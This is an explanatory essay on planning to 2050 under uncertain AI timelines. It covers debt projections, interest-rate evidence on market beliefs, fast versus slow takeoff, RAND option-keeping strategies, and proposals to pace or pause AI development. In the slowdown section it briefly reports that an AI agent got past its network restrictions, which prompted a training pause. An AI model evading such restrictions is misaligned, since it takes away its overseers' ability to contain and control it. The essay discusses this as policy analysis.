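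## What should plans that run to 2050 take from these scenarios?

Every year people make plans that run to 2050 or later, and they have to make them before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. A worker aged 41 who joins a pension scheme in 2026 will start to draw on it around 2050, and a government that sells a thirty-year bond this year must repay it in 2056. A new nuclear power station might open in the late 2030s and run until the end of the century. Many countries have promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and a child who started school this autumn will be in her late twenties by then.

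### The growth that planners assume

The main long-range budget projection in the United States allows for little extra growth from AI. In the Congressional Budget Office's thirty-year baseline, federal debt rises from 100 to 172 per cent of a year's national output by 2055, according to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author. They calculate that growing half a percentage point faster each year would hold the debt near 124 per cent, and they describe this faster growth as only modestly above the American average since 2000. The baseline must therefore assume growth close to that average or below it.

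Debt responds so strongly to growth because tax revenue rises with incomes while much of government spending does not. Medicare costs depend on how many people turn 65, and once people retire, their Social Security benefits follow prices instead of wages. The 124 per cent figure is rough because the essay gives two different values for how strongly revenue responds to growth. Congress could also give the windfall away, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

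In Christiano's slow takeoff, output grows about 19 per cent a year for four years. If the debt stayed the same in dollars, it would fall from 100 to 50 per cent of output in that time. But the CBO's rules of thumb describe an economy in which people do the work, and the American government gets much of its revenue from taxes on their pay. If AI did most of the work, output could grow quickly while that revenue fell.

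Investors who hold government debt are already betting on the second half of the century. Kung, Paron and their co-author estimate that the government's budget balances over the next thirty years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, because it will mostly run deficits. Yet the debt has a market value of about $32 trillion. On this accounting, all of that value depends on what happens after 2055.

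### How much is a payoff in 2050 worth?

Suppose AI has the same chance every year of transforming the economy so much that plans based on ordinary growth no longer fit it. If the median date for this transformation is 2050, a payoff due that year has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in an untransformed economy. If the median date is 2032, that chance halves every six years, falling to about 6 per cent by 2050.

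| Median date of transformation | Chance in any one year | Chance that 2050 is untransformed | Expected untransformed years between 2026 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2032** | 11% | 6% | 8 |
| **2040** | 5% | 30% | 14 |
| **2050** | 3% | 50% | 17 |
| **2060** | 2% | 61% | 19 |

The 6 per cent applies to a benefit that arrives all at once in 2050. A solar farm that opens next year will sell electricity in every year until then. Moving the median from 2050 to 2032 cuts the chance of an ordinary 2050 by seven-eighths, but the expected number of ordinary years by only about half.

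A project can be worth funding even if its only benefit comes in 2050. Suppose a city can spend 100 million dollars on a flood barrier that will prevent damage in 2050 worth 400 million in today's money. If the median date for transformation is 2050, the city should build the barrier even if it would be useless in a transformed world, because half of 400 million is 200 million. If the median is 2032, the chance of no transformation by 2050 contributes only 25 million. But floods would still do damage after a transformation. If the barrier kept just a fifth of its value in a transformed world, that would add 75 million, and the total would exactly cover its cost.

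Another reason to save for a pension is that money matters most to people who have little of it. A worker who doesn't save because she expects AI to make everyone rich could spend twenty years in poverty if it doesn't, which is much worse than giving up some holidays to save money she turns out not to need.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification that probably makes the lowest figures too low. With Alexander's median of 2034, it gives a 19 per cent chance that AI still can't do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs in 2045, but he puts that chance at 25 per cent. Planners should also allow for the forecast itself being wrong. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in the 2032 median, and would otherwise use a median of 2050, should put the chance of an ordinary 2050 at 15 per cent instead of 6.

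How much of a payoff would survive a transformation depends on what it is.

| Decision | What an early transformation might do to it | A choice that helps in either case |
|---|---|---|
| **Pension saving** | Shares might soar or collapse; pensions tied to wages might shrink | Hold several kinds of assets |
| **Public debt** | Faster growth would make it lighter, but interest rates might rise first | Borrow for long terms at fixed rates |
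| **Power stations** | AI would need more electricity, then might find cheaper ways to generate it | Prepare sites and grid connections that several kinds of plant can use |
| **Climate targets** | Removing carbon might become cheap, or energy use might grow enormously | Make the cheap cuts in emissions now |
| **Education** | Training for particular office jobs might lose its value | Teach general skills and set money aside for retraining |

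### What do interest rates imply?

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand a higher return, so the belief that AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In its simplest form:

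r ≈ ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the expected growth of their consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The last term, x, is the yearly chance that money will stop mattering, either because nobody is alive or because everybody has all they want.

If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. If a transformation would make money useless, lenders would also need extra interest to make up for the yearly chance of one. With the chances in the planning example, a lender whose median date for a transformation is 2032 would need about 12 extra points, and a lender whose median is 2050 would need about 3.

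No rich country's government pays close to 12 per cent above inflation to borrow for thirty years. In their original post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely within that period, or might be badly underestimating how soon it would come. Low rates reflect the beliefs that investors as a group have acted on, so they are useful evidence only to the extent that investors know something about AI.

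In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025; July 2026 version), Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases where forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier. Leaving out any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern.

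The simple theory predicts instead that good news about AI should push yields up. If the formula is right, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If such effects lasted and added up, thirty releases would have taken about 1.5 points off expected growth, most of what a rich country normally achieves. That is hard to believe, so the formula is probably missing something.

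Uncertainty is one possible explanation, since people who are less sure of their future income may save more as a precaution. But Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty seems to have played little part. Another possibility is that AI will mainly enrich people who own shares, so holders of safe bonds expect to consume less even though the economy grows. Wealthy shareholders might also save most of their gains and bid up the price of bonds.

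Kung, Paron and their co-author think yields fall because faster growth would make American debt safer. They estimate that if investors fully believed in an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, far more than they did. One reader replied that nobody can calculate this without knowing how much of that growth investors already expected.

The type of model also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A theory about the speed of AI progress alone would not predict that difference.

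Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the original test because economic growth can take different forms. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, a rich person in 2050 would have little use for another dollar. If it also let people buy twenty more years of healthy life, they might save more than ever to afford them, and rates could stay low.

The level of interest rates is modest evidence that few large investors expect money to become useless by the 2030s. Changes in rates suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show whether they expect it to make most people richer. Rates could jump if investors changed their minds. If rates rose by three points, a government with debts equal to a year's output would eventually pay an extra 3 per cent of output in interest, and those payments might start to grow before the economy did.

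### Two decades of warning, or a few months

Kurzweil's timetable gives planners time to learn from what they see. Between 2026 and 2045, a pension scheme that reviews its assumptions every five years would complete three reviews, and most democracies would hold at least four general elections. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after an AI that codes better than any person. That is shorter than an annual budget cycle, so an institution would have to respond with the rules and staff it already had.

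In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, with technology advancing ten times as fast but people thinking no faster. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

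MacAskill and Moorhouse think some kinds of work can be left to superintelligence, which will be better at them. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, searching with today's methods helps only the patients who need treatment before that happens. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why other work can't wait. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and heads of governments and companies usually serve for years, so whoever is in charge shortly before an explosion will probably still be in charge when it starts. Early rules also tend to last. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and they expect important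 new ones around 2027.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. If the United States and China each fear that the other will get there first, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. They could then promise to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. Even a promise made earlier would be hard to enforce, because the winner might be strong enough to break it.

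Based on these scenarios, planners could agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each step may look too small to justify a response. A legislature could, for instance, order a review of taxes and pensions to begin as soon as AI crosses that threshold. Someone independent of the AI companies would have to do the measuring.

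MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which is cheap but can't be bought once the house is on fire. The comparison is persuasive for measures such as training civil servants to use AI or writing an emergency plan. It doesn't justify measures that would do serious harm if AI developed more slowly than expected. A country that stopped building schools because it expected AI tutors would have too few schools if the tutors came late.

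### Keeping options open

RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about national strategy in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, writes that RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now so that it can still choose its policy towards superintelligence later, because nobody knows which policy is best. The money would go to AI safety research, ways of verifying international agreements, reform of the security services, and better information for officials and the public.

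RAND's list of alternatives shows how far apart the choices are. They include a verified worldwide halt, joint development with China, American dominance, and faster development through competition. The most desperate is a set of hardened, self-sufficient settlements in which some people might survive if everything else failed. According to Clark, RAND thinks the choice depends on five uncertainties:

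- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether rival countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes, at home or abroad

This list is more useful than advice to stay flexible, because it shows what evidence should change a government's mind. For example, if danger turned out to be close, the case for buying time would get stronger. A government also can't keep every option open, because some preparations will close off others. A country can't prepare to destroy a rival's data centres and expect the rival to share them freely.

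Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy mostly amounts to acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seat belts. Other RAND work also favours preparations that don't depend on a date. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends that governments aim above all for the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, because experts disagree so much about how fast AI will advance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable. They warn that an all-out race, in which each country believes the winner will gain a permanent advantage, is itself a danger to national security.

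Resilience also suits ordinary plans. A power grid with spare capacity would help if AI companies needed far more electricity, or if a heatwave or cyberattack shut down some power stations. The grid's owners would still have to pay for that capacity in years when it wasn't needed.

### Should AI development slow down?

Governments and companies can try to change the date of transformation, which planners have so far only had to guess. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies accept outside evaluators on their premises and coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate as well. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and later in September it announced a wider pause after an agent got past its network restrictions. These pauses responded to particular failures, and nobody knows whether they will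 delay superintelligence by more than a few weeks.

Amodei does not want the United States to stop while China continues. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with him but finds the rest of his argument about China weak, because Amodei treats a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger without explaining how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

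To enforce a slowdown, inspectors need something they can count. *Pacing the Frontier*, a research agenda that Clark also summarises, distinguishes resources such as chips and researchers' time, which only one company can use at once, from algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy easily. Governments can monitor or tax chips, but they would find it much harder to control a training method that has leaked.

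Rivals also have to be able to trust each other. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this as a game in which two states can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of punishment gets weaker as AGI approaches, because less time remains in which to punish. As an invented example, suppose that cheating gains a country as much as three years of cooperation would, and that it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing the benefits of cooperation for all the remaining years. With ten years left, a country that cheats can expect to lose five years of benefits, which is more than it gains. With two years left, it can expect to lose only one year of benefits, so it gains more than it loses.

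RAND concludes that states should build verification systems early, including registers of computing power and audits of AI facilities. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to anyone else that they have stopped. This is a strong reason to start before anyone decides to slow down, so that slowing down remains an option.

The first argument against slowing down is that it would delay AI's benefits, especially in medicine. Clark reports several other objections. A slowdown might concentrate power among those allowed to continue, and governments might find bad rules hard to undo, as they have with nuclear power. Governments might also be able to act more precisely later, with help from better AI. And if chips kept getting cheaper during a pause, progress could jump when it ended. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months,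 so at that rate it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year pause in training. A pause that didn't also limit chip production might therefore lead to a faster takeoff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could make it gentler, because improving algorithms now would leave fewer gains for AI to find all at once. This might work if computing power then limited further progress, but it would also leave people less time for the other preparations they need to make.

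In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued against giving up whole fields of technology. He said this would deprive people of their benefits, require something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits on especially dangerous applications. His point about secrecy is weaker for the largest AI models than for biotechnology, because they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. His point about benefits is stronger, at least if he is right that medicine will begin to outpace ageing between 2029 and 2035, since many people who could have lived much longer would then die during a long delay. But he also expects people to merge with AI gradually, with time to correct mistakes, and a takeoff of a few months would not allow that time.

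*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer delay. Countries would hold back superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power, to deter either from breaking the deal. The plan would require far more cooperation than governments have shown so far.

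Even if it worked, the world would probably still be transformed by 2050. Suppose no transformation could happen before 2040, and the yearly chance after that was 11 per cent, the rate implied by a median of 2032. The chance of an untransformed world in 2050 would rise from 6 to about 31 per cent. Pension funds and city engineers would still have to plan for both possibilities, but they would have fourteen years to do it.
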